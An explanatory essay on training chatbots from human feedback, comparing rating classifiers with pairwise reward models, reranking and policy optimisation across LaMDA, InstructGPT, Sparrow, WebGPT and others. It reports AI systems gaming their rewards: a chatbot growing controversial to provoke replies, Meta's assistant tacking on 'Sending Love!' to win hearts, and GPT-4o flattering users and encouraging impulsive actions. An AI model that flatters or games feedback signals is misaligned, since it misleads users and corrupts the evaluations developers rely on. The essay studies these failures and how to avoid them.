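Most users never click a feedback button, but their behaviour may still show what they think of a reply. Pang, Roller and colleagues tested this on 3.1 million of the public chatbot's messages in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2024). They counted a reply as good if, for example, the user answered it, wrote at least 20 words, or sounded joyful. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict from the context and the reply whether the user would respond that way. They then sampled 20 candidates from a BlenderBot model with 3 billion parameters and sent the one with the highest classifier score.

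Crowdworkers compared these replies with the ordinary model's. The net win rate below is the percentage of comparisons that the new method won minus the percentage it lost. A language model evaluated the replies' other qualities.

| Signal used to choose replies | Net win rate | Controversial | Unfriendly | Asks for information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
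| User answers | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| User writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| User writes at least 5 words and sounds joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Choosing the replies that users were most likely to answer made the chatbot more controversial but no better. Pang et al. suggest that it may have been provoking people into writing back. A 20-word message can show interest or be an angry rant, and the classifier rewards both. Requiring the user's message to be joyful as well as a minimum length excludes the rants, but the researchers warn that avoiding controversy could also keep a chatbot from discussing serious subjects.

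Meta later used a similar signal on a much larger scale. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a classifier to predict when users of the Meta AI assistant would give a reply a heart ("Love") reaction. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. Across ten versions of the assistant, the classifier's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of real Love reactions.

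They then used the classifier as one of three rewards in policy optimisation, alongside models that scored helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a small weight on the classifier increased Love reactions by 9.7%, and a larger weight increased them by 28%. But the larger weight lowered the helpfulness score more, and both weights lowered the safety score. Users rarely give refusals a Love reaction, so the classifier sometimes penalised the assistant for correctly refusing a request.

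When the researchers optimised too hard for Love reactions, the assistant began ending messages with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave hearts at the end of friendly conversations, so the model had learned to imitate those endings instead of giving better answers.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. An update to its GPT-4o model, completed on 25 April, made the chatbot sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

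The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI already trained the model with several rewards, and believes the update's changes together weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, so the thumbs data probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

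OpenAI blames a combination of changes. Besides adding a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the update changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings reward.

The tests before the launch failed to catch the problem. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company measured their opinions partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on those reactions will flatter them more, and a test that counts the same kind of reactions will record this as an improvement.

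OpenAI launched the update because of positive user results and later called this the wrong decision. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block future launches over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when the user data looked good.

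## How pairwise reward models and policy optimisation differ from rating classifiers

In March 2022, two months after Google's LaMDA paper, OpenAI described InstructGPT, a family of language models that follow written instructions. OpenAI had people rank several replies to the same prompt, trained a reward model to predict the rankings, and used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely. Google, by contrast, had trained LaMDA's classifiers on ratings of individual replies and used them only to select text.

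### The InstructGPT pipeline

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, an OpenAI model that had learned only to continue text. When a prompt in French requested a story about a frog travelling to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more ideas for stories instead of writing one. The researchers hired about 40 contractors and trained the model further in three stages:

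1. Contractors wrote good replies to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them, much as BlenderBot had imitated crowdworkers.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine replies from best to worst. A reward model learned to predict their preferences.
3. For about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, the language model wrote replies and the reward model scored them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusted the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

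Ranking K replies gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, from 6 for four replies to 36 for nine. The rankings therefore contain between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, but many are redundant, because a contractor who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed each prompt's pairs as a group instead.

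The reward model is a separate network of 6 billion parameters, even for the largest InstructGPT, which has 175 billion. It reads a prompt x and a reply y and outputs one number, r(x, y). The third stage then tries to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β × ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives the reply, and π₀(y|x) is the probability given by the model at the end of the first stage. The second term penalises drifting from that starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is useful because the reward model learned mostly from the starting model's replies, so its scores are less reliable for very different text.

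Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples of the task in its input. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the reply should use only the supplied text, 21% of InstructGPT's replies contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3, and it was less toxic only when prompted to be respectful.

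Part of these gains came from imitating the contractors' replies, which had already made the model better than GPT-3 before reinforcement learning from the rankings improved it again.

The rankings were also noisy. Contractors agreed on 73% of comparisons. If chance agreement is 50%, their chance-corrected agreement is about 0.45, compared with 0.42 for Meena's sensibleness ratings, though tied rankings could change the 0.45 figure.

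| | LaMDA | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| What people supplied | Yes-or-no labels on single replies | Written replies, then rankings of four to nine replies |
| What the score predicts | Whether raters would say yes, for each named quality | Which reply people would prefer overall |
| Which network gives the score | The one that writes the replies | A separate one |
| Use during a conversation | Filters and ranks candidates | None |
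| Use in training | Selects existing dialogue to imitate | Rewards the model's own replies |
| Who balances the qualities | Developers, by setting weights | Contractors, following instructions |

Developers can use the same type of judgement in different ways, so the judgement and its use are worth considering separately. For example, Google later used a reward model trained on comparisons for Gemini, which also ranked several drafts, and Meta used a classifier of "Love" reactions in policy optimisation.

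### What the two losses can teach

A rating classifier gives each reply a score s(x, y), which the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns into a probability p between 0 and 1. If the label is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the training loss, called cross-entropy, is

loss = −[ label × ln p + (1 − label) × ln(1 − p) ]

LaMDA's loss on the rating is the same thing, with the probability coming from next-token prediction. A pairwise reward model has a different loss:

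loss = −ln σ( r(x, better) − r(x, worse) )

A pairwise reward model applies the Bradley-Terry model, which Chatbot Arena uses to compare chatbots, to individual replies. If the better reply scores 2 and the worse one 1, the predicted chance of choosing the better reply is σ(1) = 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31.

The pairwise loss uses only the difference between two scores for the same context. Suppose we add some amount f(x), which can differ between contexts but is the same for every reply to one context:

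[r(x, better) + f(x)] − [r(x, worse) + f(x)] = r(x, better) − r(x, worse)

The f(x) cancels, so the loss stays the same, and no number of comparisons can determine what f(x) should be.

This matters for safety. Suppose one user asks for a pasta recipe and another asks how many painkillers to take. The model scores two good recipes 5 and 4. It also scores two dangerous answers about painkillers 5 and 4, because one is slightly less dangerous. Subtracting 10 from both painkiller scores would not change how well the model fits its training data, which only compares answers to the same request. But a filter that passes everything above 3 would let the dangerous answers through with the original scores and block them with the lower ones.

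Because one network scores every context, the offsets aren't completely arbitrary, and a low score may well be a warning sign, though the training doesn't guarantee it. OpenAI shifted its reward model's scores so that the contractors' written replies averaged 0, but this subtracts the same constant from every score and doesn't change the differences between contexts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) advises adding a separate calibration step before using such scores as a safety filter.

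Choosing among replies doesn't require a fixed zero, since adding the same amount to every candidate leaves their order unchanged. Policy optimisation doesn't require one either, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows. For a given reward and penalty, the best possible model is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies the top of the fraction by exp(f(x)/β) for every reply, and multiplies Z(x) by the same amount, so the two cancel.

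A classifier's scores, unlike a pairwise reward model's, have a fixed zero point. Raising a score from 0 to 2 changes the predicted probability of a "yes" from 50% to 88%, and we can check which probability is more accurate against the labels. LaMDA could therefore reject every candidate for a prompt if none seemed safe enough, although that standard still depended on the rating rules and the threshold Google chose.

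Yes-or-no labels can't teach a model which of two replies is better when both get the same label, whereas one comparison can. Suppose a user has just adopted a greyhound. One reply is "Congratulations!" and the other asks whether the dog has discovered the sofa yet. Raters call both sensible, so the classifier's total loss is −ln p₁ − ln p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities it gives to each reply being sensible. Swapping the two probabilities doesn't change that total, and the loss is lowest when both equal 1.

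Rating replies on more qualities helps only up to a point. LaMDA's three quality labels build on one another, so only four combinations are possible. With Google's weights, a perfect classifier would score these combinations 0, 3, 4 and 5, so two interesting replies would tie even if one were much better.

Rating classifiers rarely give two replies exactly the same score, because raters disagree and the model learns intermediate probabilities. But these probabilities estimate how likely a reply is to pass, not how good it is. A dull reply that nobody objects to can score higher than an excellent one that a few raters find odd.

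Ranking also captures finer distinctions than yes-or-no labels. Nine replies can be ranked in 9! = 362,880 orders but labelled in only 2⁹ = 512 ways. However, a ranking doesn't show whether all nine replies are bad.

### Adding a threshold to comparisons

One solution is to let people reject every reply. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add "none of these" to each comparison and fix its score at 0. With J replies, the chance that a person picks reply i is then

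P(i) = exp(rᵢ) / ( 1 + exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_J) )

The 1 in the denominator is exp(0), the term for rejecting every reply. Adding a constant to the replies' scores now changes the predicted chance of rejection, so the data can determine where 0 should be. If a reply scores above 0, people would typically choose it over no reply.

Rho and Lee tested this with a small model that wrote positive film reviews, using an automatic sentiment classifier in place of people. With one reply sampled per prompt, the reward model accepted 104 unacceptable replies. Choosing the best of 32 raised the number to 210, although average quality improved. With more candidates, the reward model is more likely to badly overrate one, and choosing the highest score tends to select it. Using a higher threshold and generating the candidates in two batches of 16 cut the number to 63 but slightly lowered average quality.

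LaMDA is partly protected from this problem because it filters candidates by safety but ranks them by quality, so the ranking doesn't favour replies whose safety scores are most inflated. But on a prompt where nearly every candidate is unsafe, each extra sample is another chance for an unsafe reply to pass the filter.

Another solution is to collect both kinds of judgement. *Safe RLHF* (2023) has people compare replies for harmlessness, separately from helpfulness, and label each one safe or unsafe. A "cost model" c learns from both, with a loss that *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out:

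loss = −ln σ( c(x, less safe) − c(x, safer) ) − ln σ( s₁c₁ ) − ln σ( s₂c₂ )

Here c₁ and c₂ are the two replies' costs, and each s is +1 for an unsafe reply and −1 for a safe one. The first term ranks the replies. The other two push the costs of unsafe replies above 0 and those of safe replies below it, which provides the missing threshold.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that when both replies are harmless, the comparison still forces the model to give one a higher cost. The labels should keep both costs below 0, but the comparison term pushes the less safe reply's cost up while the label pushes it down. In one published example, the *Safe RLHF* cost model gave a safe reply a cost of 0.80, which classed it as unsafe. The *Certifiable Safe RLHF* model, which learned only from yes-or-no labels, gave the same reply 0.05.

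### Choosing replies or changing the model

Reranking can only choose from replies the model has already generated. If 10% of a model's replies to a prompt are good, the chance that 16 samples include at least one good reply is 1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 81%. If only 1% are good, the chance falls to 15%, and in the other 85% of cases even a perfect classifier has no good reply to choose. Policy optimisation can make those rare replies common, provided the model generates them often enough during training for them to be rewarded.

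Reranking also takes more computation for each reply, since the software must generate all 16 candidates to send one. Policy optimisation requires a lot of computation once, during training. Ouyang and colleagues report that it took 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest InstructGPT, or about 5 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, which is under 2% of the computation used in GPT-3's original training.

We can estimate how many replies it takes for reranking to use as much computation as the one-off reinforcement learning. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. With 175 billion parameters, writing 15 extra candidates of 100 tokens for each reply takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations. Reranking would therefore match the reinforcement learning after about ten million replies, which a popular chatbot can reach within days. This estimate leaves out collecting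 judgements and training the model that scores replies, which both methods need. For a research demonstration with a few thousand users, reranking would take less computation.

Reranking is also easier to undo, because changing what policy optimisation taught the model requires more training.

### How far each method moves the model

Researchers measure how far a method shifts a model's replies with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

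D(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over replies y drawn from π, of ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

If the new model is e ≈ 2.72 times as likely as the old one to write each of its replies, the divergence is 1 nat, the unit for natural logarithms.

The calculation for filtering is short. If a filter keeps a fraction a of some text, the probability of each kept item must grow by a factor of 1/a for the total to be 1 again. The logarithm of the ratio is then ln(1/a) for every kept item, and so is the average. Google kept 800,000 of 2.5 million turns for LaMDA's fine-tuning, so a = 0.32 and

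D = ln(1/0.32) = 1.14 nats

This is the shift in the text LaMDA learned from, which the model may not have reproduced exactly. The filter selected turns together with their contexts, so part of the shift is in the contexts rather than the replies. The average shift in the replies, given their contexts, can't exceed 1.14 nats and is probably smaller.

For best-of-n, let u be the fraction of the model's possible replies that score lower than a given reply. If no two replies tie, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 for a single random sample. The highest of n samples is below u only if all n are, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is

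D = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ × ln( n·uⁿ⁻¹ ) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For 16 candidates, the number the untuned LaMDA used, this gives ln 16 − 15/16 = 1.84 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit. If a model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the score favours "yes", taking more samples can at most make it always answer "yes", which is a divergence of ln 2 = 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with the number of samples. The formula is accurate when each reply is so improbable that the samples rarely include duplicates, which is usual for long replies. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) reaches the same limit by a different proof.

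Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-n can beat a single new sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time. For n = 16 that is 94%, because the new sample has a 1 in 17 chance of being the best of all 17. This limit counts wins according to the score itself, so people may see a much smaller improvement.

The divergence is an average, and the methods differ even more in how much they can change the probability of a single reply. LaMDA's filter made each kept turn about 3.1 times as common in the training text. Best-of-16 can make a reply at most 16 times as likely, because a reply must be among the 16 samples to be chosen. A reply with a one-in-a-million chance therefore stays below 16 in a million.

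Policy optimisation has no such fixed limit. According to the formula for the best possible model, if β = 0.1 and one reply scores one point above another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Policy optimisation can therefore teach a model to write replies that it almost never wrote before, including both good replies and bad ones that the reward model overrates.

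### Over-optimising a learned score

Selecting too strongly for an imperfect score can make replies worse, as Google found when it chose Meena's replies from 400 candidates instead of 20. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and it also happens with scores learned from human judgements, in both reranking and policy optimisation.

Properly measuring whether people prefer replies optimised for a reward model's score would take an enormous number of human comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised replies for the smaller models' scores and scored the results with the gold model.

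With both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and then fell while the smaller model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method, and this β is unrelated to the drift penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at twice that distance, so the gain is gone at four times the best divergence. The researchers chose this curve using up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

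Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to achieve a similar improvement, but it reached a higher best gold score. Divergence in nats is therefore a poor way to compare the methods' benefits, and the 1.14 and 1.84 nats calculated for LaMDA don't show that reranking helped more than fine-tuning.

Part of the problem is ordinary statistical noise. If a score is true quality plus an independent error, and the two have equal variance, only half of any gain in the score is real, because selection favours errors that raise the score as much as it favours good replies. With normally distributed errors, though, true quality would keep rising, but more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall, so the errors must have been worse in the unusual replies that strong optimisation finds.

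In these experiments, the drift penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and didn't produce a better gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the possible gain from M comparisons and a divergence of K, assuming that the quality of replies follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (here not the function above):

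gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

The number p is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With few comparisons, moving the model further from its starting point can't help, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to guide it. If p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only about 40%.

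The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The best achievable gain closely followed the square root of ln M, although ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. Their proof of the limit depends on how many replies the judges saw, not on whether they compared them, so a similar limit should apply to yes-or-no ratings.

Rating classifiers can also be over-optimised, as Meta found when its assistant began writing "Sending Love!" LaMDA's classifiers may have similar faults, but the filter and the small number of candidates limited how far the system could exploit them. This mild optimisation, rather than the use of yes-or-no labels, made LaMDA relatively safe from over-optimisation.

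*Direct Preference Optimization* trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, making preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the quality of models trained this way also rises and then falls, and that Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fits the results well. Correcting for the length of replies didn't prevent the decline.

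Newer reward models are also not reliable enough to optimise without limit. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five of the best and found that they were still biased with respect to length, flattery and overconfidence, and also towards the styles of particular language models.

### Who decides what matters most

LaMDA's developers named the qualities they wanted and gave sensibleness three times the weight of either specificity or interestingness. These weights are explicit, so anyone who disagrees with them can propose others. Thoppilan and colleagues also found separate measures useful for debugging, because they could examine replies that scored badly on one quality and work on that fault.

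In a pairwise comparison, the contractor weighs all the qualities of the two replies together. If one reply is more helpful and the other is more accurate, the contractor's choice teaches the reward model something about how much accuracy matters relative to helpfulness, but nobody specifies that trade-off explicitly. If OpenAI later wants a different balance, it can't adjust a separate setting for accuracy in the reward model and would normally need new comparisons.

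An overall preference can reflect circumstances that fixed weights miss. For its final tests, OpenAI told contractors that truth and harmlessness usually matter more than helpfulness, but that they should prefer a much more helpful reply if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the stakes were low. LaMDA's formula uses the same weights for a joke and a question about medicine, although its separate safety threshold accounts for some of the difference between them.

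Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness first when ranking replies for InstructGPT's reward model, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because these were what the researchers "really care about". Putting safety first in training would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request, which they left for later work. InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions, and when a prompt asked for toxic text, its output was more toxic than GPT-3's.

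Judges' habits can also affect the model in ways that are hard to trace. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the many factors involved. The researchers suspect this was partly because they had asked contractors to reward replies that admitted uncertainty. Since the reward model gave only one overall score, they had no separate "admits uncertainty" score to give less weight, and they suggested collecting new examples that target the fault.

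OpenAI also collected absolute ratings. Contractors gave each reply an overall mark from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it made something up or gave harmful advice. The researchers used these answers to describe how InstructGPT differed from GPT-3, but trained the reward model on the rankings.

Comparisons don't have to produce a single overall score, however. *Safe RLHF* trains one model on judgements of helpfulness and another on judgements of harm, then maximises the helpfulness score while keeping the average harm score below a limit. Developers set that limit explicitly, as Google set LaMDA's weights and threshold. But a limit on the average still allows some harmful replies if enough others are harmless, whereas LaMDA's threshold applies to every candidate.

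## Experiments that compare ratings with pairwise comparisons as training signals

To compare LaMDA's method with InstructGPT's in a controlled way, researchers would train two copies of one base model, one with each method, on judgements of the same replies, and then have people test both. Experiments by DeepMind (Sparrow), OpenAI (WebGPT) and Meta (Pairwise Cringe) each tested part of this, but none compared the two complete methods.

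### Sparrow's preference model and rule classifier

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot that uses Google Search to help answer questions. The researchers started from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, and collected two kinds of judgement. In one task, raters read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several possible next messages. In the other, they were given one rule, such as "Do not offer financial advice", tried to make the chatbot break it, and then marked whether it had.

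The raters' choices trained a preference model, which works like InstructGPT's reward model. The rule labels trained a classifier that estimates the probability that the chatbot broke a given rule in a conversation. LaMDA's raters had also judged replies against separate objectives, but Google merged their answers into one safety label.

The preference model has a rough zero point, which ordinary pairwise training doesn't provide. Raters could mark every reply in a comparison as poor, and training then pushed those replies' scores below zero.

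Sparrow writes eight candidates for each message, four from what the network already knows and four from search results, and sends the one with the highest combined score:

score = σ( preference score − average preference score ) × ( p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ )^(1/n)

Here pᵢ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule i. This formula penalizes a likely rule violation only lightly. Suppose it covers all 23 of Sparrow's rules, and a reply has only a 1% chance of following one of them but is certain to follow the rest. The second factor is then 0.01^(1/23), or 0.82. If the reply's preference score is one point above average, its total is 0.73 × 0.82 = 0.60, which is higher than the 0.50 for a reply of average quality that follows every rule. LaMDA's safety threshold could have removed the rule-breaking reply regardless of its quality.

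The researchers also trained the network itself. They fine-tuned it on replies that raters had preferred and on rule-abiding replies from the probing conversations, and they used reinforcement learning with a reward equal to the preference score plus the average rule score.

When reinforcement learning rewarded only the preference score, which came from pairwise comparisons, people preferred the model's replies far more often, but the model also broke more rules. Adding the rule scores to the reward reduced violations, as did training on hostile conversations, and doing both reduced them most. Glaese and colleagues point out that many of the people comparing replies had never done the rule task, so they may have picked rule-breaking replies without realising it.

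The version with both reinforcement learning and reranking did best on preference and on safety, and broke the rule under attack in 8% of probing conversations. The paper shows most of its preference results only as charts, but it gives figures for a narrower test, the share of answers with evidence that raters found both plausible and supported by that evidence:

| Model | Without best-of-eight | Best of eight |
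|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla with written instructions and examples | 70% | 71% |
| After fine-tuning on approved replies | 57% | 76% |
| After reinforcement learning | 68% (best of two) | 78% |

Fine-tuning on approved text and then choosing among candidates is close to what Google did with LaMDA. On this test, this method scored within two points of the version that used reinforcement learning, a difference smaller than the margins of error. Reranking improved the fine-tuned model by 19 points.

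This is the closest the Sparrow paper comes to comparing the two recipes, but it tests only part of the difference between them. Both versions used the same scores to choose replies, and those scores came partly from pairwise comparisons, so the result can't show whether yes-or-no labels would have worked as well. The result also excludes answers without evidence, which some models gave more often than others.

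### Specific rules and general harm

DeepMind also tested whether asking raters about specific rules produces better labels than asking them whether a reply is harmful. Raters judged the same conversations both ways. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.37 when they judged harm in general and 0.53 when the researchers combined their answers about specific rules into one verdict.

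The researchers then trained two classifiers on 70% of a set of 538 conversations and tested them on the rest. One read each rule separately, and the other learned only whether the chatbot had broken any rule, as the general safety classifiers for LaMDA and BlenderBot had done. The probability that a classifier would give a rule-breaking conversation a worse score than an acceptable one was 85% for the classifier that read the rules and 77% for the general one. With half the training data, the probabilities fell to 81% and 69%, a wider gap.

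The rules may not account for the whole gap, because the two classifiers also worked differently. One answered yes or no in text, as LaMDA did, while the other had an output layer that needed training from scratch. Still, the result suggests that Google lost useful information when it merged its safety objectives.

A list of rules can also miss some harms. When raters looked for harm in general, at least 19 of their conversations contained problems that no specific rule covered, mostly misinformation and dangerous information.

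### Best-of-64 against reinforcement learning in WebGPT

*WebGPT* (2021) compares reranking and reinforcement learning more directly. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues first trained GPT-3 to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations of people using a simple web browser to answer questions. They then trained a reward model on about 16,000 pairwise comparisons of answers. They used it to pick the best of 64 generated answers and, separately, to train GPT-3 further with PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI later used for InstructGPT.

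People preferred the best of 64 answers to the imitation-trained model's single answer 68% of the time, and preferred the reinforcement learning model's answer to that same baseline 58% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, best-of-64 would therefore beat reinforcement learning in about 61% of direct comparisons. Combining the two methods was hardly better than best-of-64 alone.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each of the 64 attempts could visit different websites, and the reward model scored the results afterwards, when it was clear which searches had been useful. The reward model was also trained mostly on answers from imitation-trained and best-of-n systems, so its scores may have been less reliable for the unusual answers that reinforcement learning produced. Reinforcement learning also makes a model's answers more alike, which leaves less variety to choose from.

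Reranking and reinforcement learning worked better together in Sparrow. This could be because Sparrow chose from 8 candidates instead of 64, which left more room for the network itself to improve, or because its reward included rule-following as well as preference.

WebGPT's results also show that a poorly tuned baseline can easily mislead. The researchers originally saw a much larger gap between imitation and reinforcement learning, but much of it disappeared when they carefully tuned the length of the imitation training and the sampling temperature. A fair comparison of LaMDA's method with InstructGPT's would need to tune both with equal care.

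WebGPT is strong evidence that a system can gain a lot from human judgements without policy optimisation, if its developers have enough compute for 64 attempts at every question. But OpenAI used comparisons throughout, so the work does not show whether ratings would have been a worse source of scores.

### Good-or-bad and pairwise versions of the same loss

Meta had trained BlenderBot 3x with Cringe loss, which learns from separate lists of good and bad replies. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, adapted it to pairs of replies by multiplying the original loss by a number between 0 and 1, which they call a gate:

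gate = σ( (b − M)/τ ), where M = ln P(better reply) − ln P(worse reply)

The researchers set b and τ to control when and how sharply the gate closes. Suppose b = 0, τ = 1, and the model is about seven times as likely to write the worse reply as the better one. Then M = −2 and the gate is 0.88, so the model learns from the pair almost as usual. If the better reply is already about 150 times as likely, M = 5 and the gate is 0.007, so the pair has almost no effect on training. The good-or-bad version can't concentrate on close cases in this way because it has no information about which replies to compare.

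The researchers compared the versions on AlpacaFarm, a test of how well models follow instructions. Each model started as Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, already trained on 10,000 demonstrations, and was then trained on human comparisons for another 10,000 instructions. For the good-or-bad version, they labelled the preferred reply in each pair "good" and the other "bad". A language model judged the replies to 805 new instructions against those of an older OpenAI model.

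| Training | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 36.7% |
| Good-or-bad Cringe loss, two rounds | 47.7% |
| PPO with a pairwise reward model | 48.5% |
| Direct preference optimisation, one round | 50.2% |
| Direct preference optimisation, two rounds | 53.6% |
| Pairwise Cringe loss, two rounds | 54.7% |

The pairwise version scored 7 points higher than the good-or-bad version after two rounds and 6 points higher after one. The good-or-bad version came within a point of PPO, a gap that could easily be due to chance with 805 instructions. On this benchmark, the choice among pairwise methods mattered about as much as whether the method used pairs.

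The comparison is also unfair to ratings because the good and bad labels came from pairwise choices, not from people rating each reply. If both replies in a pair were excellent, the good-or-bad model was still trained to treat one as bad, and if both were terrible, it was trained to imitate one of them. A person judging each reply separately would have given both the same label. The experiment therefore measures how much is lost by discarding the pairing, which may be quite different from how much is lost by collecting ratings instead of comparisons.

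A second test partly avoids this problem. Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to stop repeating itself, using nearly 50,000 pairs in which one reply repeated a three-token sequence and the other didn't, so every reply labeled "bad" had a real fault. The ordinary model repeated about 15 such sequences per reply, compared with 0.9 for people. The rating-based and pairwise versions both removed nearly all the extra repetition, though the pairwise version removed slightly more and its replies shared more words with human ones. The advantage of pairs was much smaller with these accurate labels, but avoiding repetition is also a far simpler task than following instructions.

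### Ratings and comparisons of the same replies

A fairer test is to have people judge the same replies in both ways. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had annotators score replies from Alpaca, a small language model, from 1 to 7. They also had annotators compare the replies in pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers then checked whether the reply with the higher score also won the comparison.

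The two methods gave different results for about 59% of 500 pairs, mostly because a pair was tied under one method but not the other. They produced opposite winners in only 14% of all pairs, or about a third of those where both methods produced a winner.

Some of this conflict would have occurred even if the format made no difference, because people disagree with each other. When a fourth person judged pairs that three others had already compared, they agreed with the majority 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one of the two answers was that the pair was equal. The researchers also found that pairs with conflicting results tended to be closer in quality.

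They then trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. GPT-3.5 supplied these labels, because human ones would have cost too much. Each reward model chose the best of 64 replies from Alpaca, and people judged the chosen replies against those of a stronger OpenAI model on new instructions. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate:

| How people judged the results | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
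|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Ratings | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Comparisons were the better training signal when people evaluated the results with comparisons, but had no advantage when people evaluated them with ratings. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 as the judge. This makes it hard to tell which method is better, since the test has to use one format or the other. It also weakens the evidence for comparisons from studies that evaluate their models only by comparisons, such as the Pairwise Cringe study.

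The comparisons also cost more, $600 compared with $150 for the ratings. There were nearly twice as many comparisons as ratings, but GPT-3.5 labeled almost half of the pairs equal, and those pairs can't be used with the pairwise loss. That left roughly 25,000 usable comparisons, about as many as there were ratings.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) compared ratings with pairwise comparisons more carefully, using human labels. The researchers, mostly at Nvidia, had several annotators read each pair of replies to a prompt, score both replies for helpfulness and other qualities on a five-point scale, and then say which was better and by how much. They excluded pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely or had no clear overall preference, which left 7,118 pairs.

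They trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a model must pick the better of two replies:

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ignoring how strong the preference was | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, giving strong preferences more weight | 92.7 |
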